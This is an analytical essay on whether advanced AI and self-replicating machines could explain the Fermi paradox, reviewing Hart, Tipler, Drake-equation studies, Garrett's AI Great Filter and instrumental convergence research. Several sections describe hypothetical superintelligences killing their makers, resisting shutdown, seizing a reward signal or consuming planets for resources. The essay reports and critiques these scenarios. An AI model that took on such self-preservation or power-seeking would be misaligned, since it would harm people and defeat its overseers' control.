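# Could advanced AI explain the Fermi paradox? How machine civilisations might treat living planets

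## The Fermi paradox and why machines make it harder

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the expectation that other civilisations exist and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1950 where everybody was. The Galaxy contains some 300 billion stars. Many are billions of years older than the Sun, and most probably have planets. If even a tiny share of those planets had produced technological civilisations, a few should have started a billion years or more before ours. Nobody has yet found a signal, an artefact or a visitor from any of them.

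Many of the proposed answers are that civilisations are rare or do not last. Others depend on what a civilisation would do with a living planet once it could reach one. The visitors could be machine successors, meaning artificial intelligences that outlive or replace the biological civilisation that built them. They might strip a planet's biosphere (all its life, together with the air, water and soil that life maintains) for material, keep it for study, sterilise it as a threat, or pass it by. Each of these behaviours would leave different traces on Earth and in the sky.

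### Hart's argument from absence

The astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, gave the puzzle its standard form. He began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He sorted the rival explanations into four kinds: interstellar travel is infeasible, others could come but choose not to, they have not had time to arrive, or they came and left. Hart concluded that if all four fail, we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

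Hart answered the claim that interstellar travel is infeasible by calculating how much fuel a ship would need. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 of the fuel's mass as energy. If a third of that energy goes into moving the ship, it needs 2.14 M of fuel to reach that speed, for a total mass of 3.14 M. Carrying fuel to brake at the destination multiplies the total by 3.14 again, so the ship must set out with about nine times its own mass in fuel. Hart considered this amount modest. To cope with the 88-year trip to Sirius, he suggested suspended animation, longer lives or crews that raise children on the way.

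There has been ample time to cross the Galaxy. Its disc is about 100,000 light years wide, so a traveller would cross it in 10 million years at 1% of light speed, or 1 million at 10%. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, which is long enough for a thousand crossings at the lower speed and ten thousand at the higher. Hart imagined a frontier of colonies spreading from Earth at 10% of light speed. He found that it would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about double that if the settlers paused at each stop for as long as the last trip had taken, and he rounded this up to 2 million years. Lack of time could explain Fact A only if the Galaxy took some 5,000 times that long to produce its first starfaring species and then less than 2 million years to produce its second.

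Hart argues that explanations based on choice fail because they have to apply to every species in every millennium. A taste for contemplation, for example, might keep one species at home for a time without keeping the others there.

Hart was writing about crewed ships and colonies, and much of the later criticism relies on this. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), for instance, accepts that a civilisation could spread across the Galaxy in 1 to 100 million years but doubts that any could keep up the exponential growth this takes. Other critics have pointed to population control, limits on how far a ship can go, and settlers who skip the worse planets and so leave large regions empty. All of these are reasonable to expect of a living population.

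### Tipler's probes

In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan edition of a paper first published in English in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the population with self-replicating probes. These uncrewed craft build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Many writers call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine could in theory build any device, including itself, from a program and raw materials.

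In Tipler's scheme, a civilisation launches one probe, or a few in case some fail. On arrival, the probe looks for asteroids, comets and other debris, which nearly every star system should have. It uses this material to build several copies of itself, engines included, and sends them to the nearest stars. Then it explores the system it is in and radios the results home. Each copy repeats the whole process when it reaches its star.

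The frontier advances at a speed of d / (d/v + t), where d is the distance between stops, v is the speed of the craft and t is the time that copying takes. Tipler assumed that the stars were 5 light years apart, that the probe travelled at 5% of light speed and that copying took 100 years. Each hop then takes 100 years of flight and 100 of copying, so the frontier advances by 0.025 light years a year. Even the chemical rockets of 1979, with a swing past Jupiter and the Sun, would have been enough to send a probe to another star.

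| Speed of the craft | Time to cross the disc | Crossings that fit into 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% of light speed (1979 rockets) | about 300 million years | about 30 |
| 1%, no stops | 10 million years | 1,000 |
| 5%, with 100 years of copying at each stop | 4 million years | 2,500 |
| 10%, no stops | 1 million years | 10,000 |

Machine probes avoid several things that slow a living population. The biologist Leonard Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, noted that Tipler replaced human-like colonists with machines to avoid the colonists' fragility and the cost of supporting them. A probe carries no air or food. At the speed of 1979 rockets, a single trip between stars takes 10,000 to 100,000 years. No crew would accept that, and frozen cells may not survive it, but a machine with stable memory and the ability to repair itself could stay nearly dormant throughout.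 Probes can use local material for supplies, so their makers pay only for the first launch, which Tipler estimated at about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. Probes also don't need a hospitable planet. The astronomer David Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, observes that the empty regions in models of settlement come partly from settlers preferring some worlds to others, and that this preference should matter much less for machines.

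The probes also carry on if their makers die. I take this to be the most damaging feature for the older answers.

We are unlikely to make radio contact with a civilisation that lasts only a few thousand years, but one successful launch of self-replicating probes within that time is enough to fill the Galaxy. Self-destruction therefore explains the silence only if almost every civilisation destroys itself before such a launch.

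Probes also make the paradox harder because one could have arrived at any time in the past 4.5 billion years and stayed, whereas a radio signal had to reach Earth during the 65 years or so in which radio telescopes could have caught it. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that a signal from another civilisation would have arrived in that time. Across a wide range of assumptions the median chance was under 42%, and it fell below 6% if other planets take as long as Earth did to produce a technological species. Radio silence is therefore weak evidence against the existence of other civilisations.

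Tipler's civilisation needs a computer of roughly human intelligence, which ours lacked in 1980. He expected one within a century, and wrote that computing, not rocketry, kept humanity from starting on self-replicating probes at once. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the engineer Alex Ellery (2025) likewise thinks that such probes cannot work without a sufficiently capable AI. He regards self-replication as a near-term technology that may arrive before interstellar propulsion does.

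Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that unrestrained replicators would endanger everyone, including their makers, and that advanced civilisations might avoid building them. Tipler had proposed weaving the controlling code so deeply into the program that any faulty copy would fail altogether, but nobody knows how to guarantee a machine's aims over the roughly 20,000 generations a line of probes would need to cross the galactic disc in hops of 5 light years. Still, the danger is a weaker explanation for the absence of probes than it seems, because a single careless civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy with them.

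A different objection is that the reasoning has a gap. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) calls it a sophism. The argument is that if others exist, they are probably here, and if they are here, we would probably have observed them. We have not, so they probably do not exist. *The Sustainability Solution* points out that this argument fails if we cannot say whether we would have observed them. Tipler's probes make it more likely that others would be here if they exist, but not much more likely that we would have observed them, since a small dormant machine in the asteroid belt would be easy to miss.

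### The Great Filter and the selection effect

Something stops nearly all dead matter from leading to a lasting civilisation that spreads among the stars. The usual name for the step or steps responsible is the Great Filter. It may be behind us, for example in the origin of life or of complex cells, or ahead of us, in which case most civilisations that reach our stage get no further. To explain the paradox, a filter ahead of us would have to be very reliable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) note in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that even 99% of civilisations destroying themselves would do little to resolve the puzzle.

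We can't easily infer where the filter lies from our own existence, because of a selection effect. We could only exist in certain places or times, and this biases what we observe. Someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that every ticket paid out, and will learn nothing about the odds. Similarly, every species that asks how often life begins lives on a planet where it did begin, whether that happens on half of all planets or on one in a trillion.

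The effect applies to Fact A as well. Kipping extended Tipler's argument to other galaxies with a model in which replicators spread outward from some galaxies and the regions they reach produce no new observers. (The better-known "grabby aliens" model adds assumptions about how intelligence evolves.) If the spread runs at 10% of light speed and begins 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full by now even if replicators set out from only about one galaxy in a million. Even in a universe that was 99.9% full, new observers would appear only in the remaining 0.1%, and all of them would find their home untouched. An untouched Earth is therefore, by itself, rather weak evidence about how common such machines are.

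Kipping also tries weighting each possible universe by the number of observers in it. Observers become more common as the launch rate λ rises but lose room as space fills up, so their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k combines the speed and the time available. This number peaks when about 63% of the universe is full. Philosophers disagree about whether this weighting is legitimate, and a different rule gives a different answer.

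### Perhaps nobody is there

The plainest explanation of the silence is that the Galaxy contains no one else. Many people find this incredible because of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, N, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Writers usually use a single best guess for each factor, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that this creates the paradox.

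Their toy example has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. Among 100 billion stars, that gives an expected 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, and the draw is repeated many times, the average is still 100 civilisations. But a minority of very crowded galaxies raises that average, and about 21% of the draws give an empty galaxy, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. Including the uncertainty in each factor is the only change, and it turns an empty galaxy from almost impossible into a plausible outcome.

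They analysed the Drake equation itself in two ways. First, they randomly recombined other researchers' published estimates for each factor, which gave a 30% chance that N is below one, their working definition of being alone in the Galaxy. Then they set their own ranges. Most of these span a few powers of ten, but they gave the rate at which life originates a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, because nobody knows how hard the chemistry is. With these ranges, N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, and the chance that we are alone is 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

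The result depends mostly on the enormous range assumed for life's origin, which is a judgement call but hard to call unreasonable. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of being alone in the Galaxy was still 41%. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) makes the same general point, that multiplying seven rough estimates does not give an answer accurate even to an order of magnitude.

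When Sandberg and colleagues take into account that we have found no sign of other civilisations, the chance that we are alone rises to between 53% and 99.6% for the Galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on which evidence they count. A failed search of 1,000 stars for signals barely changes the figure, while a failed search for waste heat from other galaxies raises it to 66%. The 99.6% comes from the observation that no one has settled our part of the Galaxy, which is another form of Hart's Fact A. It depends on the assumption that a spreading civilisation would have settled here and that we would know. If machines tend to leave living planets alone, much of the rise to 99.6% disappears.

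The silence is also evidence about where the filter lies. It lowers the median estimate for the fraction of habitable planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate for the lifetime of civilisations by a factor of no more than about two. Because the largest reduction is in the fraction of planets with life, the quantity we know least about, Sandberg and colleagues see little reason in the silence for pessimism about humanity's future.

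Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that the calculation ignores the one civilisation we have observed. They reject the lottery-winner reasoning and argue that we should ask how likely life on Earth was beforehand, just as we would if we saw a coin land heads ten times. On this view, models that predict far less than one civilisation in the observable universe are hard to believe. In their version of the calculation, the chance that we are alone drops from 48% to 32% for the Galaxy and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe.

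The coin analogy is imperfect because a person can see a coin land tails, but nobody can see their own planet fail to produce life. The result also depends on counting only the observable universe. If space continues far beyond it, life could be much rarer than one case per observable volume and still arise somewhere, and any observers there would see what we see. But even taken at face value, the correction leaves a one-in-three chance that the Galaxy is otherwise empty, which is a rival to any explanation based on what alien machines do.

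### Four ways to treat a living planet

If a civilisation did launch machines, it or its machines might reach or learn of a living planet. They could then use the planet as raw material, preserve it, destroy it as a danger, or ignore it. To explain the Fermi paradox, any of these responses must predict both an intact Earth, with some four billion years of unbroken life, and a sky that looks empty.

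If machine civilisations preserve or ignore living planets, it is easy to explain why Earth is intact. It is harder to explain why we see no sign of them elsewhere, because a civilisation that spared Earth but rebuilt the surrounding stars would be conspicuous. This would be loud expansion, meaning spread that changes the stars enough to be seen from far away. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that autonomous machines might instead spread in forms that are not easy to observe. Quiet expansion of this sort, by small, low-power machines that present telescopes would miss, would solve the problem if there were a reason for every civilisation to expand that way. If civilisations use or destroy living planets, Earth's survival also needs explaining. They must not have reached Earth yet, or must have come and found nothing worth the effort, and their work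 elsewhere must be too far away or too faint for us to have seen.

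## AI that destroys the civilisation that built it

A civilisation that dies before it launches any machines never affects another living planet or visibly changes the sky. If nearly all civilisations ended that way, that would explain why we have detected none. Several writers have proposed that AI destroys them. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, raised the possibility for readers in the intelligence services, and a year later the astronomer Michael Garrett published the best-known version of the idea.

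### Garrett's argument

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) assumes that technological civilisations arise elsewhere in the Galaxy and that each develops AI early in its history. In this scenario, the AI eventually becomes artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far surpasses biological minds.

Garrett sees two ways AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups could build AI into their weapons before it is superintelligent, and it could make decisions so fast that a conflict escalates into a nuclear war, destroying both the civilisation and its machines. Or an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could judge that living beings take up too much energy and space, and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save the civilisation, because an ASI would gain little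 from a biological body that is slow and fragile and takes a lot of resources to maintain.

Settlements on other planets would spread the risk. If AI destroyed one, the rest could learn from the disaster, and they could test new systems in isolation. But Garrett expects settlement to come too late. Progress in AI depends mostly on computing and data, and AI can help to improve itself. Settling another planet is constrained by energy and materials, a hostile environment, and unsolved medical and political problems. Superintelligence might be decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement could take centuries. If other civilisations develop in the same order, almost all of them will develop superintelligence while they still live on only one planet.

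Garrett concludes that a typical civilisation communicates by radio for only 100 to 200 years, and puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. He assumes that the three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and that the fractions for life, intelligence and technology multiply to 0.1, a value he calls optimistic. The number of communicating civilisations in the Galaxy at any time, N, is then about 0.01 L, or one or two. Large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once, so they could easily miss them.

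The figure of 100 to 200 years follows from the assumption that the catastrophe comes before settlement, not from measurement. A second planet would protect settlers from a nuclear war or a virus on the first, but an ASI that aimed to kill them could follow them, and Garrett himself notes that machines are especially well suited to space.

### The simulation in the press

A June 2026 article on the news site Techno-Science.net seemed to offer much stronger support. *Why the silence of aliens could be due to artificial intelligence*, by Adrien, reports that researchers simulated technological civilisations over billions of years. In one plausible scenario, a superintelligent AI used up all the available resources and its makers' society collapsed within a few thousand years. The article calls this a "fatal technological singularity".

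The article cites the journal Acta Astronautica, and its link leads to Garrett's 2024 paper. But that paper contains no simulation and no "fatal technological singularity", and its timescale is far shorter. No other study in the journal seems to fit the description, so the news site probably reported the simulation in error.

Other researchers have simulated the rise and fall of civilisations without singling out AI as the cause. IBTimes UK's *Chilling Alien Theory* describes a 2021 model of the Milky Way by Xiang Cai and colleagues, which includes the chance that life begins, the time evolution takes and the chance that a civilisation annihilates itself. The chance of self-annihilation had the largest effect on the number and age of civilisations. But this chance is an input to the model, so the result doesn't show how common self-destruction is.

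Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* covers a 2026 study by Blanco and colleagues, who modelled ten possible futures for our civilisation and ran each one 200 times over 1,000 years. Depending on the scenario, the civilisation was technologically active for between 38% and 100% of its lifespan. The modelled societies can recover after a collapse, which gives them another chance to launch probes.

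### The machine left behind

The main objection to AI as the Great Filter is that a machine capable of killing its makers would still be there afterwards, and if it then spread, it would have passed the filter even though its makers had not. Robin Hanson, the economist who introduced the idea of the filter, made the point briefly when discussing possible disasters ahead of us: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 essay, develops his remark (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI").

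The common fear that the filter lies ahead of us therefore conflicts with the common fear that an expanding AI usually kills civilisations like ours. A filter ahead of us means that most such civilisations die without leaving anything that spreads. If expanding AIs usually killed them, there could not have been many such civilisations, so the filter would be mostly behind us. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller built models in which humanity faces at most one of these dangers. He found that convincing evidence for both might be better news than convincing evidence for only one, because at least one of the two bodies of evidence would have to be misleading.

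Some supporters of the AI filter seem to assume that the AI outlives its makers. Al-Sibai reports in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"* that Bailey warns that signalling our existence to an extraterrestrial AI may not be in our interest. That advice makes sense only if such an AI is still running. Garrett, too, accepts that a post-biological civilisation could spread through the Galaxy. He infers from the lack of galaxy-wide engineering that something stops civilisations within a few centuries. But an ASI that had killed its makers with a virus would not have been stopped, and of his scenarios only nuclear war would destroy both the ASI and its makers.

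By Garrett's own numbers, the filter would have to be almost perfectly reliable. A rate of 0.01 a year means one new civilisation every century, or 50 million over the past 5 billion years. If their fates were independent, then for even odds that none of them left a spreading successor, each could have at most about a one-in-70-million chance of leaving one. Garrett mentions that biologists often prefer much lower values for the fractions of planets with life and intelligence. With those values, the filter could be less reliable, but AI would also be less necessary as an explanation, because a Galaxy with few enough civilisations would be quiet anyway.

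Ellery points out that a filter that acts after a civilisation has self-replicating probes comes too late to explain the silence. AI would therefore have to destroy the civilisation before anyone, including the AI, launches such a probe. The time between AI becoming dangerous and the first launch may be short. Garrett thinks that we might send very light craft with AI components towards Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, before the end of this century. Those craft could not copy themselves, but an ASI would presumably need less time than we would to build ones that could.

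### A successor we cannot see

The machines may survive and spread without our having seen them yet. Readers of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that they might travel at almost the speed of light. At 99.9% of light speed, they would cross the Galaxy only about 100 years behind the first light from their departure. Anyone in their path would see no sign of them until the last century or so before they arrived, and no observers would be left on the planets they had already taken.

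The same selection effect applies here and weakens the objection. But if civilisations were common and expanded this fast, the earliest would have taken the Galaxy long ago, and most observers who ever saw an empty sky would have lived early in its history. Earth, however, formed when the Galaxy was already more than half its present age. How much this counts against the idea depends on how to weigh universes by their observers, which is disputed.

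Garrett has since moved towards survivors that we cannot detect. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he proposes a "transcendence filter", in which civilisations do not die but soon stop using any technology that we could recognise. He describes a civilisation's level of technology as K(t) = K₀e^(αt), where α is its rate of growth. We can detect it only between a lower level, K_min, where its traces are too faint, and an upper level, K_max, where it relies on methods unknown to us. The time it spends between them is

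τ = (1/α) ln(K_max / K_min)

Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, so the logarithm is about 14. Even a much larger ratio would make the window only a few times longer, whereas doubling the growth rate halves it. Replacing L with τ in his version of the Drake equation gives the number of civilisations we could detect now.

| Time for technology to double | Detectable for about | Detectable in the Galaxy now |
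|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 20 years | 0.2 |

Garrett associates doubling times of a year or less with ASI. Our own history gives the idea some support, since a small number of powerful transmitters dominated Earth's radio output from about 1930 to 1990, and huge numbers of weak digital devices have since replaced them. But steady exponential growth is a strong assumption, and *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) lists things that could keep a civilisation visible for longer, such as automatic beacons and large structures that outlast their builders. Garrett also recommends searching for waste heat, because any machine that uses energy must give off heat. A short detection window can therefore explain missing radio signals, but it cannot hide machines that rebuild whole star systems, so the machines would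 also have to stay small or stay at home to go unnoticed.

### An AI that stays at home

Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that machines need not be expansionist, because natural selection did not shape them. This supports the AI filter only if the AI is aggressive enough to wipe out its makers but then has no interest in anything beyond their planet, which is an odd combination.

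Whether an AI that killed its makers would spread to other stars depends on why it killed them. If it wanted their energy and materials, it would have the same reason to want those of the next planet and the next star. Resources are an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent wants because it helps with almost any final aim. But an AI might also kill its makers only to stop them from switching it off, or from interfering with a reward signal that it had learned to control. Once they were gone, it could need only one power supply and stay on its home planet.

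Even an AI with larger ambitions has a reason to stay where it is. Light takes up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so distant copies could not supervise each other. They would adapt to local conditions and pick up copying errors, and their aims might drift apart. An AI that cared most about keeping its aims unchanged might refuse to make such copies. But the same process makes it hard for a whole population of machines to stay put. If a few copies are more inclined to spread than the others, they will leave more descendants, and natural selection will begin to favour spreading.

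For these reasons, some AIs could plausibly stay at home. But this works as a filter only if nearly all of them do, across millions of separate origins, and no one has shown why an AI that kills its makers should also lack interest in the rest of the Galaxy.

### An AI that destroys itself

If an AI collapsed soon after killing its makers, we would not need to explain why we see no sign of either. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that most powerful AIs might be unstable. An AI might have goals that contradict each other, that change whenever it examines them, or that stop making sense as it learns more about the world. It could still become very powerful before the flaw made it collapse, much as humans have gained power by reasoning despite serious flaws.

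In the discussion, a contributor, Turchin, replied that an AI could build simple self-replicating probes before it failed. The probes would not think deeply enough to suffer the same breakdown, so one successful launch would be enough. Turchin added that some of the makers might survive their AI's collapse and spread without it. Raiden answered that a working probe would have to be intelligent enough to inherit the flaw, and that a failing AI would probably gain destructive weapons before it could build probes. He said he would not be very surprised if none of 100,000 such AIs ever launched one successfully.

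For an even chance of that result, each AI's chance of success would have to be below about one in 140,000. With the 50 million civilisations implied by Garrett's rate, it would have to be 500 times lower. These figures assume that each AI succeeds or fails independently, but the proposal is more plausible if all AIs share a flaw. For example, if any mind that rewrites itself must break down before it can build a probe, no such mind would succeed, however many tried. That would be surprising, and so far there is no evidence for it.

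For AI to be the filter, every civilisation would also have to build it. Many people fear AI, and another species might fear it enough to refuse. One commenter imagined a planet under a single long-lived ruler who could ban the research, and argued that a better candidate for the filter would be something that nobody fears and everybody does. Raiden replied that there might be a persuasive proof of safety with a well-hidden mistake in it. Such a proof could deceive cautious civilisations too, but it is hard to see why the same mistake would fool all of them.

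The nuclear war in Garrett's paper avoids the problem of the unstable survivor, because AI at that stage still depends on its makers and would not outlast them. But to explain the Fermi paradox, such a war must happen in almost every civilisation and leave no one able to rebuild.

### An AI with no aims of its own

A machine without desires would have no reason to go on after its makers died. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, combines this idea with a nonviolent filter. He argues that intelligent species gradually stop having enough children as they reach the top of their food chain, reduce infant deaths, invent contraception and become comfortable enough to prefer other things to raising a family.

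The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan extends the trend to a long-run level of 1.35 births per woman. In his projection, the human population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to 2 billion by 2200 and drops below 10,000 soon after the year 3000. If births settle at 0.6 per woman instead, the population drops below 10,000 in 2434.

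Projecting a few decades of falling birth rates over a thousand years is very uncertain. Any group that kept having larger families would make up a growing share of the population and could reverse the decline. Dougan allows that the population might recover but sees no evidence that it will. Even on his figures, billions of people remain for more than a century after the peak, which is enough time to launch a probe. He suggests a shrinking society may lack the workers for such projects, but he also expects machines to take over much of the work.

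Dougan recognises that machines could carry on the expansion, and asks why we do not observe this. He suggests that machines probably never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop when the last of their makers dies. If they did become conscious, he reasons, we would see them colonising the universe.

The weak step is the link between consciousness and colonisation. A probe of the kind Tipler described needs a program, materials and energy, but it doesn't need to experience anything. It also doesn't need living owners. An automatic mine would keep digging after its owner died until it broke down or ran out of ore, and a self-replicating probe would keep copying itself for as long as it found material. A conscious machine, on the other hand, might prefer to stay where it was. Even if we knew that no machine had ever spread through the Galaxy, we would learn something about how machines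 behave, or how few civilisations built them, but nothing about whether they are conscious.

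## Living planets used as raw material

Machines that leave their home system will need matter and energy to copy themselves and carry out whatever aims they have, and a living planet has both. The expectation that they would use such a planet comes mostly from the study of AI risk, which considers machines built by humans on Earth. Some parts of that argument are stronger, and others weaker, when the planet's inhabitants did not build the machines.

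### Why almost any aim calls for resources

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still do great harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to improve itself, protect itself and its goals, and acquire resources, unless its designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies, which he called "drives".

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue instrumental goals such as survival and resources, because these help with so many final aims. Bostrom also held that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final aim. A superintelligent machine whose only aim was to calculate more digits of pi could still use every computer it managed to build, and any matter it could make into computers.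 In his 2014 book on superintelligence, he noted that humans might be a threat to such a machine and are certainly a physical resource. Forests and oceans would also be physical resources for it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step an agent shares out its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. It tries to maximise the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions, s₁ to sₙ:

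U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. It still has a reason to harvest the region if the extra resources are useful anywhere else and harvesting replaces whatever it uses up, as solar panels replace the energy used to make them. The agent then gains without losing anything it values. It will hold back only if it values the region's present state for its own sake, and even then it may harvest the region if the resources are worth more to it elsewhere. Travel to new regions is useful for the same reason.

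In this model a living planet is like any other region, so an agent that is merely indifferent to life would destroy it. But the model counts only the final state of the universe, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. It also assumes that more resources would still be useful to the agent. Tipler objected in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Whether this holds depends on how much matter and energy a living planet would add to what the machines already have.

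### Wanting resources and taking them

Critics of the thesis mostly accept that resources are useful but question whether machines would therefore pursue them. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that becoming a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Similarly, a machine whose only aim was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources.

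Gallow then asks how a perfectly rational agent would behave if its desires were random. He assumes that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one possible world to another, and that how much it likes one world is no evidence of how much it likes any other. In any single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. So if such a machine had only two options, mining a living planet or leaving it alone, it would be equally likely to choose either.

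With three or more options, some biases appear, including one toward acts with predictable outcomes. The value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out. An act with one nearly certain outcome is more often very good or very bad, so it is more likely to be the best option. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in an act's value is proportional to √(Σp²), where p is the probability of each outcome. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

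Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards gathering resources. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the first of these, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

However, random desires are a strange model of a machine that somebody built. If a machine likes a world with a million paperclips, it will probably like one with two million even more, but Gallow's assumptions rule out this kind of inference. Aims that are easier to satisfy with more matter could be much more common among real machines than among machines with random desires.

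Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that showing an AI would seek power is not enough to show it would cause a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they care about other things too. An AI would have to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival.

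Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between a limited number of states, each with its own reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, keeping more options open is the best choice at least as often as keeping fewer open. Turner and colleagues model being switched off as a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is the best choice in most shuffles.

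Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the machine can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles of the machine's values favour going there and never leaving. We could then disarm a dangerous machine by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, the number of available states must be a poor guide to what a machine will do. Thorstad adds that training does not shuffle an agent's values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street, but that does not mean a person who helps her across nearly became a robber.

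Thorstad thinks training can give machines a reasonable grasp of morality. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to speed up the research by giving everyone tumours. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a powerful machine would act, but it shows that a model can identify when following its instructions literally would be monstrous.

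Giving an AI its makers' values would protect the makers more than anyone else. Even an AI that had learned those values perfectly might dismantle a planet of microbes on the other side of the Galaxy if its makers saw nothing wrong with that.

### When power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that a second does and more, an agent with randomly chosen aims is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the range in every direction, virtually every agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get the larger range.

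Many positions cannot be ranked in this way, because which one gives an agent more power depends on its aims. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

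Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, and much less about agents surrounded by rivals. A machine civilisation spreading through a region with no other technology is closer to the first case. A biosphere of microbes could not resist, bargain or retaliate. But the civilisation would have many lifeless worlds to use, so one living planet might add little to its power.

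The critics have shown that there is no general proof of what a powerful machine will do, but this does not establish that machines would leave living planets alone. The raw-material view requires only that some machines use living planets. If ten civilisations each launched machines, and each civilisation's machines had an independent 50% chance of consuming living planets, the chance that none did would be about one in a thousand.

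### Destruction without hostility

In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Berezin (2018) suggests that the first life to reach other stars wipes out all its competitors, probably without noticing. He compares this to a construction crew that demolishes an anthill because it has no incentive to protect the ants. He argues that even if the members of a civilisation were careful, their self-replicating probes probably would not be.

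Berezin's argument concerns life that keeps growing and eventually needs more room, since life that never leaves its home planet has no effect on the paradox. The growing life could be biological, or it could be a single rogue AI that fills a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself. Berezin thinks it is pointless to ask why an AI would do this, because his argument only requires that one could. Filling the Galaxy would take far less time than the 3.5 billion years that life on Earth took to produce intelligence, so the first species to start would usually finish before a second one was ready to begin.

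Berezin explains our survival by the selection effect and concludes that we are the first. He considers this worse than extinction because it implies that we will do the same to everyone else.

But the selection effect implies only that no expansion has reached us, so one could already be under way in a distant galaxy. If we are the first civilisation, none has destroyed another yet, and the sky is empty because nobody else has developed this far. Berezin's mechanism would prevent a second civilisation from arising, but something else, such as the rarity of life, would have to explain the long wait for the first.

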